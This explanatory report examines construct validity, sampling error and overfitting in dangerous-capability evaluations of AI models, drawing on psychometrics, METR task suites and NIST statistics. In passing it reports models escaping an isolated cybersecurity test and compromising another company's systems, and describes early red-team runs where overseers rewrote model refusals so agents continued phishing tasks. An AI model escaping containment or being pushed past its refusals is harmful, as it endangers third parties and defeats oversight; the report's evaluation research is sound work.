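# Construct validity and overfitting in dangerous-capability evaluations built around a few reference tasks

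## What are dangerous-capability evaluations, and why do they rest on a few tasks?

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model has abilities that could contribute substantially to severe harm if someone misused the model or if it acted without control. For example, a model might break into a power company's network, guide someone through making a pathogen, or keep copies of itself running with nobody in control. Whether a model would be inclined to do harm is a separate question, which alignment evaluations address. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction and lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition. The paper is about harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

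*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a skill dangerous only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. Even a very good explanation of uranium enrichment may not meet that standard, because a reader without centrifuges or fissile material is still far from building a bomb.

Developers run these evaluations on their own models. They may also give outside researchers access, or have an independent auditor test the model and judge whether it is safe to release. The results inform decisions about whether to start or continue a training run, whether and how to release the model, what to report to outsiders, and how tightly to guard the system. These decisions often depend on a capability threshold, the level of a capability at which a developer or government has said it will act. In some evaluations,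 the model works through a task alone. Others are uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who don't.

### From a decision to a task

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of steps that leads from a worry to a test a computer can run and score, and illustrates it with one example. In the example, a decision-maker must choose whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and fears that it would enable software developers with no security expertise to attack critical infrastructure.

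The chain starts with the decision, because the decision determines what the test must deliver. In the example, experts will analyse the results before anyone acts on them, and the decision-maker cares only about the coming year and about infrastructure within its own jurisdiction. This reduces the work, since nobody needs to write a nuclear scenario if the state has no nuclear plants.

The next step is a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm with the model's help, and by what steps. Here the attackers are insiders, developers who work for the infrastructure operators. A risk scenario makes the threat model concrete by specifying details such as the class of target and the time frame. In one of the paper's examples, a security expert uses an AI system to build malware on a par with Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and attacks a reactor out of personal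 resentment.

The designers derive the critical capability from the scenario by asking what the attacker lacks. An insider can already program, knows the plant, and has little use for reconnaissance from outside. He probably cannot get from the machine he controls to the more important ones while still being able to run malicious code. Security people call this lateral movement, and Gekker and colleagues make it the capability to test.

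Designers then set the threshold: 10% of the time, the AI system can generate code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping the server it runs on. They can test this against the security products that the state requires operators to install. According to the paper, experts should agree on the threshold at the design stage, because disagreement over what it means does far more harm after the results are known.

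The threshold doesn't specify what the 10% is a percentage of. A system that always gets through one network in ten and never gets through the other nine would meet it, and so would a system that gets through any network on one attempt in ten. With the second system, an insider who can make ten independent attempts unnoticed has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of success, whichever operator employs him. With the first, repeated attempts don't improve his chances. A test on a single network would score the first system at either 0 or 100%, depending on which network the designers built.

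Someone then has to pick a specific network, a step the running example stops just short of. The network will have a certain number of machines, a particular operating system, one brand of intrusion detection, and perhaps a password left in a file where it should not be. The literature has no settled name for the concrete scenario designers have in mind at this stage, so this report calls it a "reference case". A reference case could equally be a single laboratory procedure. A reference task is a runnable test drawn from a reference case, and designers use it to settle the format, scoring and difficulty of everything that follows.

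A proxy task is a safe or cheaper task that stands in for a harmful one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) requires that a proxy task be feasible to run and that performance on it correlate with the capability of interest. Its proxies for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must extract a hidden string from a target system. A task can be both a reference task and a proxy, because "reference" describes its role in the design and "proxy" describes its relation to the harm. An evaluation suite is a set of evaluations that designers assemble to inform one decision about risk.

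Now suppose the team writes ten tasks based on its one network. The tasks include finding the stray password, using it on the file server and moving from there to the backup machine. The suite produces ten scores, but every task shares the same layout, operating system and detection product. A model that cannot cope with that product may fail all ten tasks for that reason alone, and a model that happens to know the product well may pass them all. Because the team has sampled ten steps but only one network, the scores provide much less evidence about how the model would perform on other networks, which are the ones the decision-maker is worried about.

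### Why the number stays small

Writing more tasks would cover more cases, but no suite could cover them all. Gekker and colleagues point out that even a single class of software vulnerability has so many meaningfully different instances that a complete suite is impractical. Every suite is therefore a sample, and the samples are so small mainly because of cost.

Good tasks are long, and experts have to write them. In a public call for tasks, since superseded, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomy, wanted each task to take a human professional more than two hours, and ideally some to take more than twenty. It also wanted assurance that no bug or loophole would decide the outcome. Using exercises from the internet is risky because they or their solutions may be in a model's training data, a problem called contamination, and the model could then reproduce an answer it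 could not have worked out.

Someone must then find out how hard the task is for people. A score means little for a threshold unless the designers know how a novice and a trained attacker would do on the same test, and the experiments needed to establish this are expensive. They are also imperfect because, as Goemans and colleagues note, study volunteers may not share the motives or practical constraints of real attackers. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in its suite but had measured human times for only five of them. Three attempts at each of the 31 would take at least 744 hours of skilled labour, not counting attempts abandoned partway through.

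Tests can only be so realistic. The most faithful test of the insider example would be an attack on a working water utility, which nobody will permit, so the team has to build an isolated replica, and the isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS concludes from this that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or advanced laboratories, and should not try to. Isolation also changes what the test measures. A model with internet access can look up a known vulnerability, in which case the task no longer tests whether it can discover one. Without access, the model lacks a resource that real attackers have, so the test is less realistic.

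Finally, the tasks can be dangerous to share. Shevlane and colleagues warn that other people could train models on a dataset built for testing dangerous capabilities, and that published results might draw attention to an attack nobody had thought feasible. A team with good tasks therefore has reason to keep them private, and the next team may well have to write its own from scratch.

### Two early suites

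METR, then called ARC Evals, produced one of the first suites of this kind. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) used 12 tasks they had written to assess how close models were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means earning money, buying computing power with it, installing copies of themselves and changing course when a plan fails. The easiest task was to search a filesystem for a password, and one of the hardest was to get a particular student's university login by phishing. They tested four agents, each made up of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

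The runs needed a lot of human labour. In the phishing task, an overseer intercepted the agent's emails and played the student, a real person who had consented. When a model refused to continue, the overseer rewrote the refusal as a statement of willingness, which happened ten times in one phishing run. Across 48 runs, the agents completed a task nine times, always one of the same four easy tasks.

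Twelve tasks are very few from which to conclude anything about survival in the wild, and the team did not treat them as a random sample. It chose tasks it judged easier than replication, so that an agent able to replicate would almost certainly complete most of them. Failing the tasks is therefore evidence that an agent can't replicate, although passing them would prove little. The team also picked tasks with different obstacles, because an improvement in one skill might let an agent pass several closely correlated tasks at once. This is a sensible way to learn more from a small suite, but it relies heavily on the designers' judgement of which tasks are easier. The results also cover only the four agents the team built. The team concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, but said the tests could not rule out the capability in near-future agents with better scaffolds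 or further training.

The resources METR released in 2024 included longer tasks, some of which take experienced people up to a week. METR labelled the collection a beta version and acknowledged that it had few tasks, especially hard ones, and that the tasks were not "that closely tied to particular threat models". They measured something more like a general ability to do professional engineering and research without supervision. That generality makes the suite reusable, but anyone using it still has to argue that a given score implies a risk of a particular harm.

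In the same release, METR measured the effect of its own elicitation on a fresh set of tasks to guard against overfitting. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts. Prolonged practice on particular tasks can lead to overfitting, where a design, an agent or a model fits those tasks so closely that what works on them fails on others of the same kind. The usual protection is to tune on a development set and measure on a test set of separate tasks. In the 2023 suite, by contrast, the team had developed its web-browsing tool on two of the twelve tasks, or on parts of them, and marked those two in its results.

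Suites in 2026 are bigger but still have too few long tasks. METR's suite had 228 tasks in January and was "nearly saturated" by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tests before a release can be far smaller. For its September assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks, and it said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

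### The gap between score and decision

A decision about a model depends on its capability, but a score only measures its performance on the tasks. In the insider example, the decision-maker's question is about every operator in the jurisdiction over the next year, while the test measures whether a model can wipe a server in one replica network. Psychologists use the word "construct" for something they want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as a personality trait. Construct validity is the degree to which a test's scores reflect the construct and support the claims that people make from them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to language models. Goemans and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a model fail a set of vulnerability tasks and concludes that it is poor at finding vulnerabilities. That conclusion assumes that the tasks and test conditions represent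 the real world, which scores on those same tasks cannot establish. If the assumption is wrong, a developer may release a dangerous model after a clean result, or may hold back a harmless one and give people less reason to believe the next warning.

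## What would show that the tasks measure the capability?

Evidence that the tasks measure the capability has to come from something other than scores on those tasks. Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test developers should investigate before publishing a test, and it distinguished four kinds of validity. Two of the committee's members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the newest kind, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

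The other kinds of validity suit a tester who can say exactly what he wants to know. An employer who has applicants manipulate wooden blocks wants to know who will do the job well, so he compares the test scores with later job performance, which measures the test's predictive validity. If he measures both at about the same time, it is concurrent validity. A driving school that wants to know whether its pupils recognise road signs can test them on a sample from the official list, which gives the test content validity.

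Construct validity is needed when neither an outcome nor a list of cases is enough to define the quality being measured, which is true of most dangerous capabilities. Nobody can list every network an attacker might encounter, and a developer can't wait for real attacks to find out whether its test works.

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support using X to predict sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure something else, such as academic ambition. So the investigator collects more results. Scores on X also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and they are highest among patients diagnosed with anxiety. They hardly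 correlate with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety is this whole pattern of results, including the correlations close to zero.

This is worth the trouble because people use the score to predict behaviour beyond what was tested. A counsellor has to forecast how a client will behave in situations for which nobody has computed a correlation, and needs a general idea such as anxiety to do it. The decision-maker in the insider example has the same problem with every network that nobody has replicated.

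Later work combined the separate kinds of validity into one. Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called the division into content, criterion and construct validity "fragmented and incomplete", partly because it left out the social consequences of using a score. Messick lists six aspects of a single judgement: the content of the tasks, the process by which people solve them, the structure of the scoring, how far the results generalise, how they relate to other measures, and the consequences of using them. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so it is unknown for many popular measures.

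### Trying the evidence on capture-the-flag puzzles

Suppose a team uses capture-the-flag puzzles to measure skill at vulnerability research, which is finding unreported flaws in software and showing how an attacker could use them.

The team can check content coverage before running any models by listing what vulnerability researchers do and comparing the list with the puzzles. The researchers' work includes choosing a target, reading a great deal of code with nothing wrong in it, forming a suspicion, building an exploit and deciding when to give up. In a puzzle, the solver knows that somebody has planted a flaw, the program is usually small, and finding the hidden string confirms success. Two hundred puzzles could cover every known class of flaw and still leave out the search through sound code, which may be most of a researcher's work.

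Transcripts show how a model got its answers. A model might extract the hidden string by exploiting the flaw, find it in a log file, or remember it from a solution posted online. The score is the same in all three cases, but only exploiting the flaw is evidence of the skill.

Convergence means that the scores agree with a differently built measure of the same skill. For instance, the team could collect open-source programs with flaws that the maintainers repaired after the models' training data ended, give models the unrepaired versions, and count the flaws they find. Models that do well on the puzzles should do well here too. If they don't, something is wrong, but as Cronbach and Meehl point out, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct. Perhaps "vulnerability research" is two skills, reading code and building exploits, and each test mostly measures one of them.

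The team also needs to check for discrimination, or discriminant validity, which means the puzzle scores should correlate less with scores on a chemistry exam than with the count of repaired flaws. If the correlations are equally strong, the team has no grounds for calling the result a vulnerability-research score in particular.

Finally, scores on the tasks could predict an outside criterion, such as the number of new flaws in real software that maintainers confirm over the following six months. This evidence is the most persuasive but takes the longest to collect. It is also imperfect, because a model working on neglected software will have more flaws confirmed than an equally skilled one working on a well-maintained browser. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because it agreed with their sense of touch and later trusted more than touch itself.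 A good test can likewise become more trusted than the criterion that first supported it, but only after many other results agree with it.

In a similar case from biology, Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model's ability to identify errors added to published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment. The test puts a mistake in an otherwise correct protocol, but a real experiment can fail even when the written protocol is perfect. An enzyme may have degraded, or the user may have skipped a step without noticing, so the model has to ask the right questions and suggest a control experiment that would separate the possible causes. Batalis allows that the two abilities may overlap. A team could investigate how much by giving the same models both the planted errors and a set of real failures whose causes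 a laboratory later worked out. Until someone does, scores on planted errors may overstate or understate a model's ability to troubleshoot real experiments.

Batalis makes a similar point about answer formats. Most readers would find it harder to name the capital of Laos unprompted than to pick it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both questions give evidence about geographical knowledge, but a novice in a laboratory won't have a list of answers to choose from.

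### Splitting a score into parts

A simple model makes convergence and discrimination precise. For one AI model on one test,

score = loading × ability + task-specific part + noise.

The ability is the construct. The loading is a fixed number for each test that measures how strongly its scores depend on the ability. The task-specific part is whatever helps or hinders this AI model on this test only, such as familiarity with one brand of intrusion detection. Noise is the variation in scores when the same model retakes the same test. Kearns (2025) gives the version for many tests and several abilities in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. It is x = Lf + e, where x holds the scores, L the loadings and f the abilities, and e combines the task-specific parts with the noise.

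If scores and ability are each scaled to have a variance of 1 across AI models, and the puzzle test has a loading of 0.8, the ability accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in scores. Suppose the task-specific part accounts for 26% and noise for the remaining 10%. If the team runs the whole test twice, the two sets of scores will correlate at 0.64 + 0.26 = 0.90. This high correlation makes the test look excellent, even though more than a quarter of it comes from peculiarities of the puzzles. Repeating the test averages out the noise but doesn't reduce the task-specific part.

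A second test of the same ability helps because its task-specific part is different. Suppose the first test has a loading of 0.8 on the ability and the second has a loading of 0.7. If their task-specific parts are unrelated, the tests will correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and that correlation will come only from the shared ability.

Tests can also correlate because they share a format. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed separating the effects of construct and format by measuring each of several constructs with each of several methods. The invented correlations below cover two subjects, vulnerability research and laboratory biology, each tested with an automatically scored quiz and an open-ended task graded by an expert. Each column shows a different possible set of results.

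| Pair of measures | Two distinct abilities | Format dominates | One general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability quiz and vulnerability work | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Biology quiz and biology work | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Vulnerability quiz and biology quiz | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Vulnerability work and biology work | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Vulnerability quiz and biology work | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
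| Vulnerability work and biology quiz | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

With two distinct abilities, measures of the same subject correlate at about 0.72 (0.85 × 0.85) and measures of different subjects at about 0.36 (half of that), assuming each measure has a loading of 0.85 on its subject's ability and the two abilities correlate at 0.5. When format dominates, a model's result on one quiz predicts its result on the other quiz better than it predicts any real work in the same subject. With one general ability, every pair correlates at 0.72. A team with only the two vulnerability measures would see 0.72 in both the first and last columns and would reasonably report that its tests converge, but it would need the biology measures to find out that they don't distinguish between the subjects.

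Such a table requires scores from many AI models, and most private suites lack them. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.92, so the team couldn't tell 0.72 from 0.36. The models also aren't independent draws from a stable population. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the population changes quickly. Many models are variants of one another, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of models.

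### How often authors look for the evidence

*Measuring what Matters* is the best available survey of how benchmark authors handle these issues. It started with 46,114 articles from six machine-learning and language-processing conferences, searched their titles and abstracts for language-model benchmarks, and used a language model to screen out the irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the rest, kept 445, and recorded how each one defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored them and justified its claims.

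Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases, all the tasks came from datasets that were easy to get, and in another 27.0%, some of them did. Such datasets can have peculiarities nobody chose. For example, contest problems written for pupils without calculators contain numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so scores on them won't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

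Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers were lenient and accepted even an argument that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar abilities, the minimum needed to claim convergence.

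These figures depend a good deal on judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which probably include most of the suites used to make decisions about dangerous capabilities. Those suites may be better or worse, because they usually have a threat model, which requires some definition of the capability being measured, but they have fewer tasks and fewer models to compare.

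The review recommends that researchers define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative tasks and be open about the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors and argue explicitly for validity. Error analysis is especially useful to a small team because it requires no extra models. If a model fails the puzzles because it misreads the required answer format, its failures are weak evidence about its ability to do vulnerability research, and reading twenty transcripts may be enough to discover the problem.

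### Measuring validity

Since that review, researchers have started to compute convergence and discrimination from large collections of scores. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the models barely differed on them and four because the results depended too much on answer formatting. They then compared how each pair of the remaining 48 ranked the models.

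Benchmarks of the same capability ranked models similarly, but so did most benchmarks of different capabilities. Rankings on reasoning tests agreed with rankings on knowledge tests about as well as with rankings on other reasoning tests. Desai and colleagues checked this on individual questions with a statistical model that predicts the chance of a correct answer from the model's ability and the question's difficulty. They fitted it to pairs of benchmarks, once with a shared ability and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, and tested both versions on answers they had held back. Separate abilities hardly improved the predictions for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test. They helped far more when one benchmark measured refusal and the other measured over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests, which suggests the method can detect a real difference.

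Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, in that those with the same label often correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly built, since a concept such as bias may have several unrelated aspects. But a developer that reports only one bias benchmark has not reported on the other aspects. The accuracy score of a benchmark called BBQ, which recent commercial releases often report as their only measure of bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, John and Maria often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or just because it reasons badly.

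The format column of the invented table also has a real counterpart. Desai and colleagues studied benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, first dividing them into those graded by a language model and all others. Sharing this kind of grading strongly predicted whether two benchmarks would agree, but sharing a concept did not. When the benchmarks were divided into three formats instead, both mattered, and format mattered about twice as much. Two tests in which a model grades open-ended answers about pathogens or attack plans may therefore agree because they share a grading method, so citing them as independent confirmation could be a mistake. This is only indirect evidence about dangerous-capability suites, because the study excluded every benchmark that takes more than a single exchange, including long tasks in which an agent works with tools.

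A single broad ability might explain why capability tests distinguish so poorly between capabilities, and Kearns investigated whether such an ability is anything more than model size. The data were public leaderboard scores for 4,395 open models on 19 multiple-choice subtasks about logic, language and counting. In an ordinary factor analysis, which models each score as a weighted sum of underlying abilities plus error, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor.

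Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences the abilities and the abilities, plus error, produce the scores. It also replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, since scores can't fall below guessing or rise above 100%. The dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that it had been a stand-in for size, but the thesis's own results don't quite support this. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to account for most of the change. Including size did improve the balance of fit against complexity.

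Kearns also used the estimated abilities to predict scores on held-out subtasks. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for an established method that compresses the scores without allowing for measurement error. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. The structured model is a sensible way to set up the problem, but it is still unproven that the abilities it estimates carry over to new tasks better than simpler summaries do.

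Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied newer systems and benchmarks closer to real work. Zhu used a July 2026 snapshot of a commercial leaderboard, with 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. (A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting.) Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they stand in for paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. Zhu tested whether these four measure anything that academic tests miss, using hypotheses and thresholds fixed in advance.

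A structural test looks for a separate factor, and Zhu found none for the economic benchmarks. The twelve benchmarks correlated at 0.79 on average. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and scores on it followed the models' release dates fairly closely. Removing the effect of release date lowered its share to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range for that drop included zero.

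Zhu got a different result from a predictive test, which hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven, first using their plain average and then using three factors. For the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%. The gain was small but statistically significant with linear methods. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, the average predicted better than the three factors.

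The two results are compatible. A group of benchmarks counts as a separate factor only if it stands out clearly from what random data would produce, which is hard to show with 96 configurations, but a much weaker pattern can improve predictions. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight benchmarks that were not economic, so the gain shows that a single average loses information about the whole collection, not that economic work is a distinct ability. The study did not hide all four economic benchmarks at once, which Zhu acknowledges would have been a harder test of whether economic work is distinct. A team with a new suite could apply both tests with little extra work if it can run the suite on models that already have public scores.

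### Is it all general ability?

If one broad ability explains most of the differences between models, a costly suite of hacking or biology tasks may just be another measure of general ability. This is an extrapolation, since none of these studies included a suite built for a dangerous capability, but it has some support. Zhu's economic set included Terminal-Bench, whose tasks require an agent to work at a command line, and its results were much like those of the academic tests. Desai and colleagues also cite Ren and others, who found in 2024 that rankings on many safety benchmarks closely follow general capability.

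Suppose puzzle scores correlate at 0.9 with a general index. The index then predicts 81% of the variance in puzzle scores, so the puzzles are largely redundant. A developer could save a lot of money by running them only occasionally, but it would also have little basis for telling a regulator that it had measured cyber skill as something distinct from what the index measures.

The remaining 19% of the variance still matters near a threshold. Among models with the same general index, puzzle scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.44 (the square root of 0.19), compared with 1 across all models. If the index puts a model half a standard deviation below the threshold, and errors are normally distributed, the model has about a one in eight chance of being above it. That chance is too high to skip the test when the harm is an attack on a water utility. The correlation across past models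 also may not hold for the next one. A developer may train a model heavily on exploits, or remove virology papers from its training data, and either choice could make the specific skill higher or lower than the general index predicts.

More fundamentally, redundancy is not reassuring because correlations measure how models differ from each other, not how capable each one is. If five models that solve 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% of the puzzles instead solved 61, 62, 63, 64 and 65%, the correlation with the general index would be the same, but the models would be more dangerous. A successful intrusion also does the same harm whether the model is especially good at intrusion or good at everything. A generally able model may be dangerous because its ability is general, since an attack also requires planning, programming and recovery from mistakes.

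How well a test must distinguish a specific skill from general ability depends on the claim it supports. The claim that a model can move through a network and wipe a server requires good coverage and, ideally, an outside criterion, but it doesn't require cyber skill to be a separate factor. The claim that the model's danger comes from specialised knowledge does require that separation, as does any plan to make the model safe by removing the knowledge. If the danger comes from general ability, deleting exploit code from the training data may achieve very little.

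General ability causes the most trouble when evaluators interpret low scores. Suppose a model fails a long intrusion task because it loses track of its notes after three hours. It may be harmless on its own for now, but the insider in the earlier example can keep his own notes, and he may need a model that knows how to get past the detection product. *Measuring what Matters* recommends testing the supporting skills separately. Doing so here could distinguish a model that lacks the dangerous skill from one that has it but can't stay organised long enough to use it alone.

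## How much can a few tasks say about tasks nobody tried?

"Success rate" can mean how often a model succeeds on the tasks in a suite, or how often it would succeed across the wider set of tasks that the suite represents. In the insider example, the decision depends on the rate across all the operators' networks. A team can measure the rate on its own tasks as precisely as it likes by running them more often, but extra runs soon stop adding information about the other networks.

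In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised the same confusion in experiments on how people process words. A researcher might show forty people ten nouns and ten verbs, find that they read the nouns faster, and check statistically that the difference would hold for other people. Researchers drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general but rarely checked that the difference would hold for other words. Clark wanted them to treat the words as a sample too, so that differences between words would add to the uncertainty. A year earlier, Cronbach and three colleagues had published a full account of generalizability theory, which researchers can use to divide the variance in test scores among sources such as tasks, graders and occasions, and then work out how many of each a test needs.

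The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws this distinction for AI models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026. NIST calls a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". In its examples, which cover 22 models and three benchmarks, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider. One model can therefore be statistically significantly better than another on a benchmark without being significantly better on the larger population of similar questions.

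### More runs or more tasks

To derive the size of the error, let p be a model's true success rate on one task, meaning the rate it would reach over endless runs. The decision-maker wants to know the average of p across the wider set of tasks. The variance of p across that set is B, the between-task variance. Runs of the same task also vary around that task's p, and W is the average of this within-task variance.

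Averaging n runs on one task reduces W to W/n. It doesn't reduce B, because all n runs share the same task. A task's average score therefore has a variance of B + W/n, and averaging over k independently drawn tasks divides this by k:

variance of the suite's average = B/k + W/(kn)

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Suppose B is 0.09 and W is 0.16. These values would fit a model that succeeds half the time overall, since for pass-or-fail runs B and W must then add up to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

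| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error for the wider set | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.146 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.135 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.073 | 0.028 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.057 |

With five tasks, doing ten times as many runs lowers the error for the wider set of tasks by only 7%, and no number of runs could bring it below 0.134. Running fifty tasks once each takes the same number of runs as running five tasks ten times each, and gives half the error.

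As the last column shows, a team that ran each of five tasks 100 times could correctly report that the model's success rate on those tasks is 50%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. That looks precise, but the 95% interval for the wider set of tasks is about 38 points either way. It is this wide partly because the team has to estimate the spread between tasks from only five of them, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from the usual 1.96 to 2.78.

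Writing a task usually costs far more than running it, so a single run per task is seldom the best use of a budget. The most economical number of runs per task is √[(cost of a task ÷ cost of a run) × (W ÷ B)]. If a task costs as much as 100 runs, that is about 13 runs per task, and any remaining money is better spent on new tasks.

Real tasks can differ more than the invented ones. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running measurements, a GPT-5 agent always passed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed half its attempts at the mixed tasks, the variance between tasks (B) would be about 0.17 and the variance between runs of the same task (W) about 0.08. The average success rate on five such tasks, with ten runs each, would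 have a standard error of 0.19. The true split is probably a little less extreme, because a model with a 90% chance of passing a task will often pass all of a handful of runs.

The balance between B and W varies from one kind of task to another, even when the averages match. NIST compared word problems about small tables with problems that ask whether an argument is logically valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both. On the table problems, their results varied less across repeated runs of the same problem but more from one problem to the next. Adding questions would therefore improve the estimate for the table problems, while extra runs would help more for the logic problems.

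### When the model never succeeds

If a model fails every run on every task, its scores don't vary, so estimating B and W from them gives a standard error of zero. Five failures can't justify that certainty, so this case needs a different calculation.

Suppose the model would succeed on a fraction p of attempts at tasks drawn at random from the wider set. The chance that it fails k such tasks, with one attempt at each, is (1 − p)^k. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

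upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

The bound is 45% after 5 tasks without a success and 26% after 10. It takes 59 such tasks to bring it down to 5%.

The insider example had a threshold of 10%. A model with exactly that success rate has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of failing on all five randomly drawn networks, so the team should expect a clean result even from a model that counts as dangerous under the team's own rule. To rule out a 10% success rate with the usual 95% confidence, the team would need to see the model fail on all of 29 networks.

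Running each task more than once doesn't necessarily lower the bound. If a model fails all ten runs on each of five tasks, putting 50 into the formula gives a bound of 5.8%, but this is only right if the model has the same chance of success on every task. If it always succeeds or always fails at any given task, the nine extra runs per task add no information and the bound is still 45%. A team that doesn't know which case applies has to use 45%.

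The same arithmetic explains why nobody publishes figures for very high reliability. In notes on the limits of its own method, METR (2026) estimates that finding the length of task a model completes 99% of the time would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Applied to failures, the formula shows that a model must pass 299 tasks in a row before one can rule out a failure rate of 1%. METR adds that the share of broken or unfair tasks would have to be far below 1%, since otherwise even a perfect model would seem to fall short.

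All these bounds assume that the team drew its tasks at random from the wider set. If it chose five networks because they were cheap to build, the 45% bound applies only to such networks.

### Tasks that come in families

The formulas also assume that each task is a separate draw, and the ten tasks on a single replica network are not. When tasks come in families of m, and the success rates of two tasks in the same family have a correlation of ρ, k tasks are worth about as much as

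k / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the ten tasks on one network are worth 1.8. A hundred tasks on that network would still be worth slightly less than 2.

If the suite of twenty tasks from the table consists of four families of five, again with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, it provides only as much information as 6.7 independent tasks, and its standard error rises from 0.073 to 0.12. Failures also become less reassuring. Twenty independent failures give an upper bound of 14% on the success rate, but if the tasks in a family are always passed or failed together, the team has seen only four independent failures and the bound is 53%.

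A team can estimate ρ by checking whether a model's results on one task predict its results on other tasks in the same family better than they predict its results in other families. With only four families the estimate will be poor, so it is safest to count families rather than tasks.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the best-documented attempt to draw a general conclusion about capability from a limited set of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Models usually finish much faster than people, so the time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage rather than how long the model works.

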